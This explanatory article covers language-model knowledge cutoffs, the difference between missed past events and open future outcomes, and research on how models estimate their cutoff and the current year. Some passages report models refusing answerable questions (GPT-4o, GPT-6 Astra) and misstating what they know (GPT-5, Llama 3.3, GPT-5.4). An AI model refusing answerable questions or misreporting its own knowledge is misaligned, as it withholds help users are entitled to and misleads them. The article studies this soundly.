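# Knowledge cutoff versus the open future in language model uncertainty

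## What is the difference between an event the model missed and an outcome nobody can know yet?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict text by training on an enormous collection of web pages, books, articles and code. A developer gathers text up to some date, filters it, trains the model on it, then trains the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The developer usually releases the model some months after collecting the newest text, and people use it for months or years while its stored knowledge stays the same. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains nothing, or almost nothing. A model can look up later events if it has a search tool. Otherwise, it has only its training and whatever the user or the developer puts into the conversation.

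When someone asks about an event after the model's cutoff, the event may have already happened, so that other people know the outcome and the model does not, or it may still be in the future, where nobody knows the outcome. These cases are easy to confuse. "I have no information about that" is true in both, but it leaves out what the person most needs to know, which is whether there is an answer to look up.

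### Three dates

Whether a question is about an event the model missed or an outcome nobody can know yet depends on the cutoff date, the date of the event and the date the question is asked. Suppose a model's training text ends in June 2026, and on 6 December 2026 a user asks it who won the men's football World Cup final in July 2026 and who will win the final in 2030.

Spain beat Argentina 1–0 in the World Cup final on 19 July 2026, with a goal by Ferran Torres in the 106th minute, according to PBS News' *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0* (2026). The model's training text ends a few weeks before the match.

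| When the event falls | Example | Where things stand on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | The 2022 final | The training text contains the result |
| After the cutoff, before the question | The 2026 final | The result is public, but the training text lacks it |
| After the question | The 2030 final | There is no result |

Events in the middle row are post-cutoff past events. The bottom row contains open outcomes, which are still undetermined when the user asks.

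Events move up this table as time passes, even if the model doesn't change. On 1 July 2026 the winner of that summer's World Cup final was an open outcome. By 20 July it was a post-cutoff past event. The training text is the same on both days and includes previews, squad lists, betting odds and early results from the tournament. It contains less about the 2030 final, but everything it has on either final was written beforehand. To place the 2026 final in the past, the model therefore needs some idea of today's date as well as the text.

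### Missing information and chance

The two finals show the difference between what researchers call epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing information, and learning more would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty (psychologists tend to write "aleatory") comes from chance in the world, and no available information removes it. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) illustrates the contrast with two questions: whether the Amazon is longer than the Nile, and whether a fair coin will land heads at least once in two flips. Someone can look up the rivers in an atlas but can't look up how the coin will land.

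Epistemic uncertainty can also carry high stakes. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) opens with Barack Obama's decision to raid a compound in Pakistan where intelligence agents suspected Osama bin Laden was living. Obama later called it "a 55/45 situation". Those odds reflected how much American intelligence knew, because bin Laden was either in the house or not, and a good enough look inside would have settled the question.

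In December, a single headline would resolve the model's uncertainty about the 2026 final, but no headline announcing the 2030 winner exists yet.

### Why chance depends on the time

In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), the philosopher David Lewis worked out how this contrast relates to time. He distinguished two meanings of "probability": credence, which is how strongly a person believes something, and chance, which is how strongly the world tends towards an outcome, whatever anyone believes.

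Lewis's main example is a coin toss at noon. In the morning, a person who is sure that the coin is fair should have a credence of 50% that it will fall heads. Learning that the coin fell heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses should not change that credence if they remain sure that the chance this time is 50%. Lewis calls such uncertainty resilient. If a fairly reliable witness reports in the afternoon that the coin fell heads, the person's credence should rise to nearly 100%, even though they are still just as sure that the chance just before noon was 50%.

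Chances also change as events unfold. Lewis imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and chooses each turn by tossing a coin. The chance of reaching the centre by noon may be 42% at the start. It falls to 26% by 11:30 after some bad turns, then rises to 78% by 11:45 after better ones. The walker reaches the centre at 11:49, and the chance is 100% from then on. Spain's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup presumably also rose and fell from match to match, then became 100% at the final whistle.

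That a past event has a chance of 0 or 1 follows from a rule that Lewis called the Principal Principle. Let A be an outcome, such as heads. Let X be the proposition that the chance of A at time t is x. Let E be any admissible evidence, meaning evidence that bears on the outcome only by bearing on its chance. As a rule, facts about history up to time t are admissible. The principle is then

C(A | X and E) = x

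where C is any reasonable set of starting credences. In words: someone who knows the chance, and has nothing but admissible evidence besides, should believe in the outcome to exactly that degree. Now let t be a time after the toss, and suppose the coin fell heads. A is then a piece of history, so it can stand in the place of E, which gives C(A | X and A) = x. But the credence in A, given A, is 1. So x must be 1. If the coin fell tails, the same steps give heads a chance of 0. "What's past is no longer chancy," as Lewis put it.

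A person's credence need not change when the chance does. Someone who slept through the toss at noon and has heard nothing should still have 50% credence in heads. Lewis shows that a person's credence in an outcome should equal the average of the chances they consider possible, weighted by their credence in each. In the morning, the sleeper was certain that the chance of heads was 50%. In the afternoon, they have 50% credence that the chance is 100% and 50% credence that it is 0%, which still averages to 50%.

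Suppose a language model's training text supports a credence of 15% that Spain win the World Cup in 2026 and 15% that they win it in 2030. In December 2026, the chance that Spain won the July final is already 1, so the model's 15% reflects its ignorance of the result. The chance that they win in 2030 is still between 0 and 1, so the 15% for that year reflects, at least in part, the chance itself. Whether it is enough to report a single probability is a separate question.

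*Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* notes that Lewis also held that chance and determinism exclude each other. This is awkward for his account, because if the laws of nature and the present state of the universe fix the future, the labyrinth walker never had a 42% chance of anything. Lewis thought that real coin tosses do involve chance, because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break at random between the coin and the air. Not everyone wants probability to depend on such physics. *A Modest Proposal About Chance* (2011) describes a push by David Albert, Barry Loewer, Elliott Sober and others to recognise objective probabilities even in a deterministic world.

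### Is the future open?

The worry that the future may already be fixed is much older than probability theory. In *De Interpretatione 9*, Aristotle held that a statement about what is or what has been must be true or false, but that for particular things still to come "it is different". If it were already true today that there will be a sea battle tomorrow, he reasoned, nothing could stop the battle, and nobody would have any reason to deliberate or take trouble over it. He concluded that tomorrow there must either be a battle or not be one, but that neither outcome is necessary on its own.

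This claim is about truth, not about what anyone knows. Andrea Iacona illustrates the difference with a second battle in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents*. "There was a sea battle yesterday" is true or false because of what happened yesterday, even if someone has no idea whether there was one. Similarly, the result of the 2026 final makes a claim about its winner true or false, even if a model doesn't know the result. On Aristotle's view, nothing yet makes a claim about tomorrow's battle or the winner of the 2030 final true or false.

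Modern philosophers disagree about what to put in place of Aristotle's answer. Jan Łukasiewicz added a third value, indeterminate, alongside true and false. But this makes "either there will be a sea battle tomorrow or there will not" indeterminate too, even though it seems certain. Supervaluationists avoid this by counting a statement about the future as true only if it holds in every possible future, so the either-or statement is true while "Spain will win in 2030" is neither true nor false. But that seems to confuse truth with inevitability. If a man at the races says "Frisco will win" and turns out to be right, most people would say he spoke truly, even if the horse might have lost. John MacFarlane makes the answer depend on when one assesses the statement, so the prediction of a sea battle is neither true nor false when assessed today, but true when assessed during the battle.

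Patrick Todd goes further and holds that all such predictions are false. Green (2023) explains in *The Open Future*, a review of Todd's book of the same title, that Todd reads "will" as "in every future still available". If the present leaves a matter undetermined, no outcome occurs in every available future. Green finds it hard to accept that, on the eve of a battle everyone expects, the statement that no battle takes place the next day would be true and would become false only when the fighting began.

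Others think the answer to a question about the future already exists. Ockhamists say that one of the many possible futures is the actual one, so "Spain will win in 2030" is already true or false, though neither outcome is inevitable. Eternalists hold that future events are as real as past ones. Determinists hold that earlier states of the universe, together with the laws of nature, fix every later state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these views need not all be true together, since the future could be real without being determined by the present.

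A person asking a language model a question does not have to choose among these views, because the two finals differ in the same way under all of them. On 6 December 2026 anyone can look up who won in July, but there is no record yet of who will win in 2030. An Ockhamist believes that the 2030 question already has a true answer but cannot find it out, since a world in which Spain go on to win may be identical up to now to one in which they lose. A determinist would need to measure the present state of the world and calculate forward from it, which no one can do for a football match four years away. So the useful question is whether a record of the answer exists or, if not, whether someone can work it out.

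Forecasting also makes sense if the future is open. Arthur Prior objected that bets on an open future would make no sense, because at the time of the bet there is nothing for the bettor to be right about. According to Green, Todd replies that a bet is an arrangement to pay out according to how things turn out, and that whether it is sensible depends on "the strength of the world's current tendencies". A philosopher who thinks "the coin will land heads" is false can still accept that a fair coin tends equally towards heads and tails. An estimate of Spain's prospects in 2030 is equally reasonable on any of these theories.

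### Past does not mean knowable

So far, only the past event has had an answer. This is common, but it doesn't have to be the case.

| | Someone can find the answer | Nobody can find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Past** | Who won the 2026 World Cup final? | Did a mosquito annoy Caesar as he crossed the Rubicon? |
| **Future** | Will there be a solar eclipse on 2 August 2027? | Who will win the 2030 World Cup final? |

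The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Caesar's mosquito. By Lewis's reasoning, the chance of the event is now 0 or 1, and in principle the uncertainty is purely epistemic. In practice, nobody recorded what happened, so waiting won't help, and neither will checking a recent source, though that is sensible advice for the 2026 final.

The eclipse, by contrast, falls after both the cutoff and the question, yet a model with a June 2026 cutoff can still answer correctly. Well before anyone trained a language model, astronomers had published tables showing that the Moon's shadow would cross southern Spain, North Africa and the Arabian Peninsula that day. The prediction could still fail, as could a prediction of tomorrow's sunrise, but it needs little hedging. A model that declines to answer because the date is past its cutoff has made a mistake. The cutoff limits what text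 the model has learned from, and some of that text is about later dates.

The line between an event the model missed and an outcome nobody can know yet is not always clear. A jury may have reached a verdict but not yet read it out, so twelve people know it and the public does not. Most forecasts also involve both knowable and random factors. Ülkümen and colleagues use football as an example. Part of the outcome is knowable from the strength of the teams, how they match up and who plays at home. Another part is random, because the weather, the players' state of mind and the coaches' arbitrary choices vary from one occasion to the next.

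Lewis shows with a calculation how such a mixture becomes one number. A person does not know how biased a coin is. They give 27% credence to a 50% chance of heads, 22% to a 35% chance, and 51% to an 80% chance. Their credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80, or 62%. Testing the coin would narrow down the three hypotheses but would not reveal how the next toss will fall.

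The same is true of the 2030 final, except that some of what can already be known about it dates from after the model's cutoff. In December 2026 an ordinary football fan knows that Spain are the reigning champions and have two World Cup titles (FIFA, 2026). The model's training text records only one title and contains nothing about injuries, retirements or new coaches since June. So even when nobody can know an outcome yet, a model's guess may be less informed than that of the people around it.

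### "70% sure" and "a 70% chance"

English has two common ways to put a number on a belief. Ülkümen and colleagues proposed that people use confidence statements, such as "I am 70% sure", to express epistemic uncertainty, and likelihood statements, such as "I think there is a 70% chance", to express aleatoric uncertainty. They tested this in six studies.

A search of every *New York Times* article from 2008 and 2009 found 965 expressions of uncertainty about real events. Of these, 361 used confidence wording ("sure", "confident" or "certain") and 604 used likelihood wording ("chance", "likely", "likelihood" or "probability"). Two judges who did not know the hypothesis coded the context of each. Likelihood wording made up 71% of the statements about future events, compared with 45% for past events and 46% for present ones. Confidence wording appeared in 62% of the statements where the judges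 thought the uncertainty lay in the speaker's lack of knowledge, and likelihood wording appeared in 73% of those where they thought it lay in the world.

Statements about future events used the language of chance clearly more often than statements about past events, but nearly half of those about past events used it too. A reader who saw the word "chance" in one of these articles could not conclude from that alone that the event was still to come.

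Two studies then asked people to choose between "sure" and "chance". In one, 154 students at the University of Southern California saw ten events each, such as whether the university's team would play in the Rose Bowl, and picked whichever sentence sounded more natural, "I am __% sure" or "I think there is an __% chance". They also rated how knowable and how random each event seemed, on scales from 1 to 7. Each extra point of knowability raised the share choosing "sure" by only about three percentage points, and each extra point of randomness lowered it by about two. The probabilities students gave differed more, averaging 75% when they chose "sure" and 53% when they chose "chance". So a listener who hears "sure" may learn as much about how probable the speaker finds something as about the kind of uncertainty involved. In the other study, with 40 students, those who felt more in control of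 their lives used "sure" more often about their own futures, but the researchers found no reliable link for events in the outside world.

Listeners also notice the difference. The researchers showed 128 students pairs of speakers who gave the same figure for the same event in different words. For example, one speaker was 70% sure he would win a poker tournament, and the other thought there was a 70% chance that he would. The students then judged which speaker was thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of all the players. The 105 students who always matched the two explanations in a pair to different speakers gave the predicted answer on an average of 7.8 out of ten items, compared with the five expected from guessing.

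The last two studies tested whether changing the wording changed how people thought about uncertainty. In one, 374 online participants completed sentences that began "I am 60% sure that" or "I think there is a 60% chance that", or close variants. The participants and two independent judges later rated the events in the first kind of sentence as more knowable and less random. In the other, 299 students at UCLA estimated whether a friend called Tom had worn a cap to a lecture the day before. Each student was given a vague or somewhat firmer impression of having seen the cap, and was told that Tom wore a cap either a few times a week or almost every day. Students who filled in "__% sure" gave more weight to the impression, while those who filled in "__% chance" gave more weight to Tom's habit. The average estimate was about the same under either wording.

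Tom's cap is a past event, and people easily put a "chance" on it. They could do the same with the 2026 final. Someone who missed the match and reasons from the betting odds may well say there is a 15% chance Spain won, and the sentence sounds natural even though the result has been public for months. The students in the poker study inferred from such wording how the speaker had reasoned, but the researchers did not ask them whether the event was already over.

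## Do models know where their own knowledge ends?

Real cutoffs are less sharp than the one in the World Cup example, where the training text included everything up to June 2026 and nothing after it. This is because people keep writing about an event for years. The 2022 final produced match reports that night, then interviews, biographies, quiz questions and many passing mentions. A model whose text ends in June 2026 has learned from three and a half years of this writing, but from only a few weeks of writing about a big match played in May 2026. It is therefore more likely to know the score of the 2022 final, even though both matches took place before the cutoff.

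Software shows the same effect. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests how well models write code for different versions of programming libraries. It sorts 29 library versions by whether they were released before or after each model's published cutoff. On the parts of the libraries that change between versions, average scores fell by 4.8 points across releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. Scores on the parts that stay the same did not fall. The researchers attribute the decline to how much code using each version people had written by the time of training. That would explain both drops, since the training text contains no code using versions released after the cutoff.

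*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan et al., 2026) contains 200 multiple-choice finance questions about each month from January 2023 to September 2026. The paper fits each model's monthly accuracy with a curve that slopes down from a high plateau to a low one. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Haiku 5.5. The model's accuracy began to fall in October 2025 and reached the low plateau in June 2026, so its knowledge was already declining eight months before the official cutoff.

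A model's effective cutoff for a subject is the date up to which it knows that subject well. This date is often earlier than the developer's stated cutoff, and it can vary by subject.

### Old answers to current questions

Early research studied temporal misalignment, the mismatch that occurs when a model is used on text from a later period than its training text. Lazaridou and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap* (2021), found that models are worse at predicting text written after their training period. Luu and colleagues, in *Time Waits for No One!* (2022), found that the mismatch also lowers the performance of models trained further for a particular task.

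In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) instead examined which answer a model gives when its training text contains both an old answer and a newer one. They used GPT-4 to turn Wikipedia tables of year-to-year changes into questions that do not mention a date. They kept 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023, and almost 16 on average. They checked 200 questions by hand and found 185 to be sound.

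The researchers compared each answer with the correct answer for every year from 2000 to 2023. They used the F1 score, which measures word overlap from 0 for none to 100 for a perfect match. The model's answers best fit the year with the highest average score. For Meta's LLaMa2, which has a stated cutoff of September 2022, that year was 2019.

They then tried three ways of moving the largest version of LLaMa2 towards 2022:

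- **Prompting.** They added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, after five worked examples with answers from that year.
- **Fine-tuning to a year.** They trained the model further on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers. They chose questions that the model could already answer some of the time, to avoid teaching it to make up facts it had never learned.
- **Adaptive fine-tuning.** For each training question, they worked backwards from 2022 until they reached a year whose answer the model seemed to know. They then trained it to state that year before giving the answer.

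| LLaMa2-70B | Match with 2022 answers | With partial credit for older answers | Match with the best-fitting year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 17.2 | 34.1 | 55.9 |
| Prompting | 27.4 | 40.3 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning to 2022 | 27.9 | 40.7 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 40.0 | 57.9 |

The partial credit shrinks by a fifth with each year an answer is out of date, so an answer from three years earlier earns about half credit. The scoring in the last column is lenient, because a model has many chances to match a correct answer when a question has 16 of them. Even so, the uncorrected model often gave an answer that had once been right.

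Fine-tuning to 2022 raised the match with that year's answers by 62%, even though the questions still contained no date. The model does not seem to have learned the new facts during fine-tuning. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions, and the model improved no more on the test questions most similar to the training ones than on the rest. Training on answers from random years also did not make its answers more recent. So LLaMa2 had already learned many of the newer answers and was not using them. But 27.9 is still a low score, and the researchers got better results when they trained the model to match 2019. They suspect that the training text contained too little about the most recent years.

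Current models know far more than LLaMa2, which Meta released in 2023, but many still default to old answers. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests 16 models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. When asked about units that the reform had absorbed into others, 12 of the models gave only the old answer at least 89% of the time. The other four, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, did so between 6% and 70% of the time. Most of the models that knew about the change gave the old answer to a plain question but the new one when the question named the reform. Stale questions are different because their answers change after the cutoff, so the model has had no chance to learn the new ones.

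### Measuring a cutoff from outside

Developers rarely publish their training text, so researchers have to infer where a model's knowledge ends. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, did this with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N words, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(word | the words before it) )

where p is the probability the model gives to each word. A model that gave every word a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. Text that resembles the training text tends to have a lower perplexity.

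The researchers collected about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and saved a monthly version of each from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the opening of each version, discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of values, and averaged the rest by month. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Three models trained on the Pile, a public text collection, had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020. That is the date of the Wikipedia copy in their training text, which the Pile includes three times. RedPajama's training text included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. The researchers searched that text and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia articles were versions from before 2023.

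This is partly because most developers train on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A Common Crawl collection from 2023 contains many Wikipedia versions going back to 2016, often copied onto other websites. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model's training text still contained Wikipedia articles. Developers also run software to remove duplicates, but it misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers.

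Removing duplicates from training data can make a model more out of date. In a version of the Pile without the extra copies of the 2020 Wikipedia, the older copies from the web carried more weight, and the model's effective cutoff moved earlier.

The perplexity method also works on models whose cutoffs are known. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained separate models on text up to fixed years, and perplexity began to rise around each model's cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) extends the Wikipedia measurement to five more models to compare the results with dates inferred from verb tense.

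Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's word probabilities, which companies often keep private. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by asking models questions about the news. They had DeepSeek-V3 draft some 8,400 questions from articles published between 2021 and 2025, then checked them by hand and kept 1,713 whose answers nobody could reliably have predicted, about seven for each week. DeepSeek-V3 also scored the models' answers from 0 to 2, in close agreement with two human annotators. The researchers then used an algorithm to find dates at which a model's average score changes abruptly.

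Grok-4 averaged 1.67 until November 2024, the cutoff its developer xAI gives, and then dropped sharply. Claude Sonnet 4 had two breaks. It averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 up to December 2024 and 0.05 after that. Anthropic's stated cutoff is January 2025, close to the later break but almost two years after the decline began.

The researchers suggest that two breaks may reflect separate phases of training. But 12 models from nine developers have their first break in February 2023, and it seems unlikely that so many companies changed their training at the same point. The questions may have become harder from then on, or something may have changed in the text that all of these companies collect.

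Refusals are another complication. GPT-4o declined 99% of the questions about the period after October 2023. If OpenAI trained it to decline anything later than its official cutoff, its low scores would partly reflect that training rather than a lack of knowledge. *FinCutBench* avoids this problem by making the model choose one of four options. On that test, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both reached their low level of accuracy in June 2026, four months after Sol's official cutoff and two months after Astra's. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also warns that a model may know about events up to a few months past its stated cutoff.

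Other measurements mostly fall before the official cutoff. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, repeatedly asked models which way the market went in a given month, and looked for the last month whose outcome they recalled more than a tenth of the time. For five of the seven models with an official cutoff, that month was three to eight months before the cutoff. For one it was the same month as the cutoff, and for the other it was one month after.

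This method puts Claude Haiku 4.5's cutoff at October 2024, whereas *FinCutBench* puts it at February 2025, the date Anthropic gives. The two results are compatible, because *FinCutBench*'s estimate ranges from July 2024 to April 2025 when its questions are resampled.

How recent a model's knowledge is also depends on the subject. Meta states a cutoff of December 2023 for Llama 3.3 70B, but the last break in the model's accuracy on news questions is in September 2023. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* that its accuracy on US economic data, share prices and interest-rate decisions falls to about the level of guessing after mid-2021.

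### Asking the model

A simpler method is to ask a model for its cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues also did this, and their results include 23 models whose developers had published one. Six answers matched the published month, four of them from Meta models. The other 17 were all earlier.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured breaks on news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
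| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

A model can't inspect its training text. Unless a developer tells it its cutoff date, it has to infer the date from what it learned in training, which includes little about the last few months before the cutoff. The training text may also mention the cutoffs of older models. GPT-OSS-120B's answer, September 2021, is the official cutoff of GPT-3.5, which was released almost three years before it, though nobody has shown that the answer came from text about older models.

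Telling the model a date helps only if the date is right. In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, dmarkin reported that GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its cutoff and cited its system prompt, the text placed before the conversation. The model also would not reliably state later facts. OpenAI's documentation gives the cutoff as 31 August 2025. One person who replied reproduced the behaviour, and another user got news from as late as June 2025 without a web search. So GPT-5.4 seems to have contained information about at least some events after the cutoff it gave.

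GPT-5.5 showed a similar error. Its documented cutoff is 1 December 2025, but users in the forum thread *Stealth Model Swap?* reported that it also gave its cutoff as June 2024. When one of them asked for the latest news on the war in Ukraine, without web search, its answer stopped at late June 2024. Either a wrong date in the system prompt or the service passing requests to an older model could explain this, but the thread does not settle which happened. The reports cover only a handful of uncontrolled conversations.

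### When "I don't know" covers known facts

Even a model that gives the right cutoff may not recognise which facts it has learned. Qian and colleagues asked models about 2,226 dated facts, such as the US inflation rate in June 2023. In one version of the test, each possible answer appeared twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value". To measure knowledge, they left out figures a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Guessing on the rest would score about 27%.

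When asked for its knowledge cutoff, GPT-5 gave October 2024, one month later than OpenAI's stated date of September 2024. For facts from after the third quarter of that year, it always said it did not know, and the accuracy of its guesses fell to 33%. But it also said it did not know 46% of the facts from before then, and it could pick the correct answer for 75% of those. On this set of questions, about two-thirds of the facts it said it did not know came from this earlier period, which it knew well.

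Llama 3.3 made the opposite mistake and kept claiming to know facts for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to the level of guessing.

Newer models can be even more reluctant to answer. Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on questions about January to September 2026. When it had to choose an option, it was right 53.8% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. When it could also answer "IDK", it did so 96.4% of the time, although it was told to do so only when it lacked the information to choose. It was right on 98.4% of the few questions it answered. At least half of its "IDK" responses were therefore to questions it answered correctly when it had to choose.

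A model has to compare an event's date with its own cutoff to work out whether it has missed the event. If it places its cutoff in June 2024, as GPT-5.4 did, it will treat the US presidential election of November 2024 as an event it missed, even though its training text runs well past that date. If it places its cutoff too late, it will treat events missing from its training text as ones it should know, and may then make up an answer or take the lack of any record to mean that nothing happened.

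## What year does a model take it to be, and what should it assume?

A model needs both its cutoff and today's date to tell whether it has missed an event. It has no clock, so if neither the developer nor the user supplies the date, and it has no tool for looking it up, it can only infer the date from what it learned in training.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, published by five Stanford University researchers in August 2026, compared the year implied by a model's verb tenses with the model's answer when asked what year it is. The two can differ, and changing one often leaves the other unchanged.

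### Reading the year from a verb

A language model will probably continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", but it is more likely to continue "In 2040 there" with "will". The preferred tense switches at some year in between, which the researchers call the associative current year.

For each year from 1950 to 2050, the researchers added up the probabilities a model gave to "was" and "were" as the next word, then those it gave to "is", "are" and "will". The associative current year is the first year y for which

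p(was or were, after "In y there") < p(is, are or will, after "In y there")

They grouped the present with the future because English often uses the present tense for future events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". In every model they tested, the five verbs received over 90% of the probability on average, so other continuations matter little.

They measured 13 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and converse.

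| Training cutoff | Base models | Associative current year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Pythia (three sizes), GPT-NeoX-20B, GPT-J-6B | 2019 or 2020 |
| Early 2023 | OLMo-7B, Falcon-RW-7B | 2022, 2021 |
| June 2023 | RedPajama-7B | 2021 |
| December 2023 | OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-7B | 2023, 2024 |
| December 2023 | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (three sizes) | 2022 |

The associative current year was off by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method from *Dated Data* on the same models. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years, but OLMo2-7B then did not switch tense until January 2029, five years late.

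These averages make the method look a little better than it is. All the cutoffs fall in 2020 or 2023, so guessing 2023 for every model would have been off by only 1.15 years on average. But the tenses do separate the two groups, since every model with a 2020 cutoff switched by 2020 and every model with a 2023 cutoff switched after 2020. Eight of the 13 estimates were too early and one was too late.

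The switch seems to come directly from the wording of the training text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the text it used for OLMo2, so the researchers could count how often phrases such as "In 2019 there was" and "In 2019 there will" appear in samples of it. OLMo2's pre-training uses a large web collection in the first stage and a smaller, curated one in the second. By the same definition, the switch year in the text is 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. Between the stages, the smaller OLMo2 model's switch year moved from 2021 to 2023, and the larger model's moved from 2022 to 2024.

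The researchers report the same shift from past to present in two more sets of sentences. The first used six other openings, including "In the magic show in 2019, there magically". The second had 12 sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019" and "The mood is celebratory in 2019".

The shift disappeared when they named an event instead of a year. They gave phrases such as "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there" to four versions of OLMo2. Those Games are in 2028, well after the models' cutoff, yet the models preferred the past tense, as they did for the other events on the list. Perhaps this is because people mostly write "During the Olympics, there..." once the Games are over. Users tend to ask about named events, and we can't tell from a model's associative current year which tense it will use for them.

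The researchers also could not infer the year from the models' answers to questions about 18 facts that change periodically, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics and the latest Nobel laureate in physics. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff 4% of the time and an older one 81% of the time. After post-training, the models declined to answer 54% of the questions and gave the current answer to 25%.

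### How a model stores the tense of a year

Each layer of a model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a single direction, meaning one weighted combination of these numbers, that determines the tense.

They did this in OLMo2-7B by swapping values between sentences. Suppose the two prompts are "In 1850, there", which the model would normally continue in the past tense, and "In 2900, there". The researchers replace the value along the chosen direction for "1850" with the value at the end of "2900". If the direction carries the tense, the model should now continue the 1850 sentence with a present or future verb. The researchers used a search procedure to adjust the direction so that the swaps worked as often as possible on 20,480 pairs of sentences, then tested it on 1,024 other pairs.

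They found a direction that worked in layers 4 to 22 of the model's 32. Swapping along a random direction gave the expected tense in only 14% of pairs, the share where both years called for the same tense anyway. Values from phrases without a year, such as "In Amsterdam, there", mostly failed. But values from numbers in arithmetic, such as the 1945 in "7 * 8 + 1945 is", worked over 90% of the time in five early layers. In those layers, the direction seems to respond to any number that looks like a year.

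On the researchers' account, a model retrieves the tense that goes with 1850 much as it retrieves a fact such as the capital of France. If so, it doesn't need to store a value for "now" and compare each year with it, which would help explain why telling a model the date has so little effect on the tenses it uses.

Models carry some trace of when they learned things. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers trained a model further in six stages, each on a different set of named entities. A simple classifier reading the model's internal values could distinguish entities in the first stage from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, though it did worse on neighbouring stages. But this trace reflects training order, and developers usually mix text from many years together, so a model may learn about a 2015 event after a 2025 one.

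### Where the stated year comes from

The declarative current year is the year a model gives when someone asks. The researchers averaged the answers to ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" For base models, which don't reliably answer questions, they used openings such as "Today, the year is".

| Version of OLMo2-1B | Year stated | Spread across prompts | Probability given to the stated year |
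|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2011 | ±15.0 years | 6% |
| After the developer's first step of post-training | 2023 | none | 60% |
| The researchers' own repeat of that step | 2023 | none | 48% |
| The same, with years removed from the examples | 2021 | none | 19% |

The base model's answers were scattered and averaged 12 years before the cutoff. After training on example conversations, the model gave 2023 every time, which was both its cutoff year and the year those examples mentioned most often.

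To find out what had made the difference, the researchers deleted every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. After training on the rest, the model's answers consistently pointed to 2021. Learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to make the answers consistent, but getting them to 2023 also required the years in the examples.

Eight further versions kept all the examples but shifted every four-digit number by a fixed amount, from 35 years back to 200 years forward. In all eight, the stated year followed the data to within one year. The version with the largest shift gave the year as 2223.

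The researchers also found no clear location inside the model for the stated year, though they found one for tense. When they switched off parts of OLMo2-7B to see which ones mattered, the results varied with the phrasing of the question. The most influential position was often the first word of the prompt, even when that word had nothing to do with time.

So a model that states a year without help is largely repeating the years in its post-training examples. This makes OLMo2's answer certain to be wrong, because its training text runs to December 2023 and nobody could have asked the finished model the question before 2024.

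### Telling the model the date

Many developers put the date in the system prompt. To test how much stating the year affects a model, the researchers gave versions of OLMo2-1B the text "The current year is", followed by each year from 1900 to 2250.

One version's post-training included a sentence of this kind. That version stated the year it was given in 94.6% of cases, but its associative current year matched the given year in only 1.7%. For a version without that training, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. Both models switched tense somewhere between 2019 and 2030, whatever year they were given.

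Only 12 of the 351 target years fall in that range, so the tense score could not have exceeded about 3%. Most of the targets are also years that no developer would put in a real prompt. The practical case is a date one or two years past the cutoff, and the evidence for that case is thinner. The researchers list results for eight of the target years. When told it was 2029, the models switched tense at 2029, but they switched at 2024 when told it was 2041 and at 2030 when told it was 2058. The stated date seems to have had some effect on tense, but an erratic one.

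The researchers also tested larger and newer models, including Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.

| Model | Stated year matched the prompt | Tense matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 29% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 31% |
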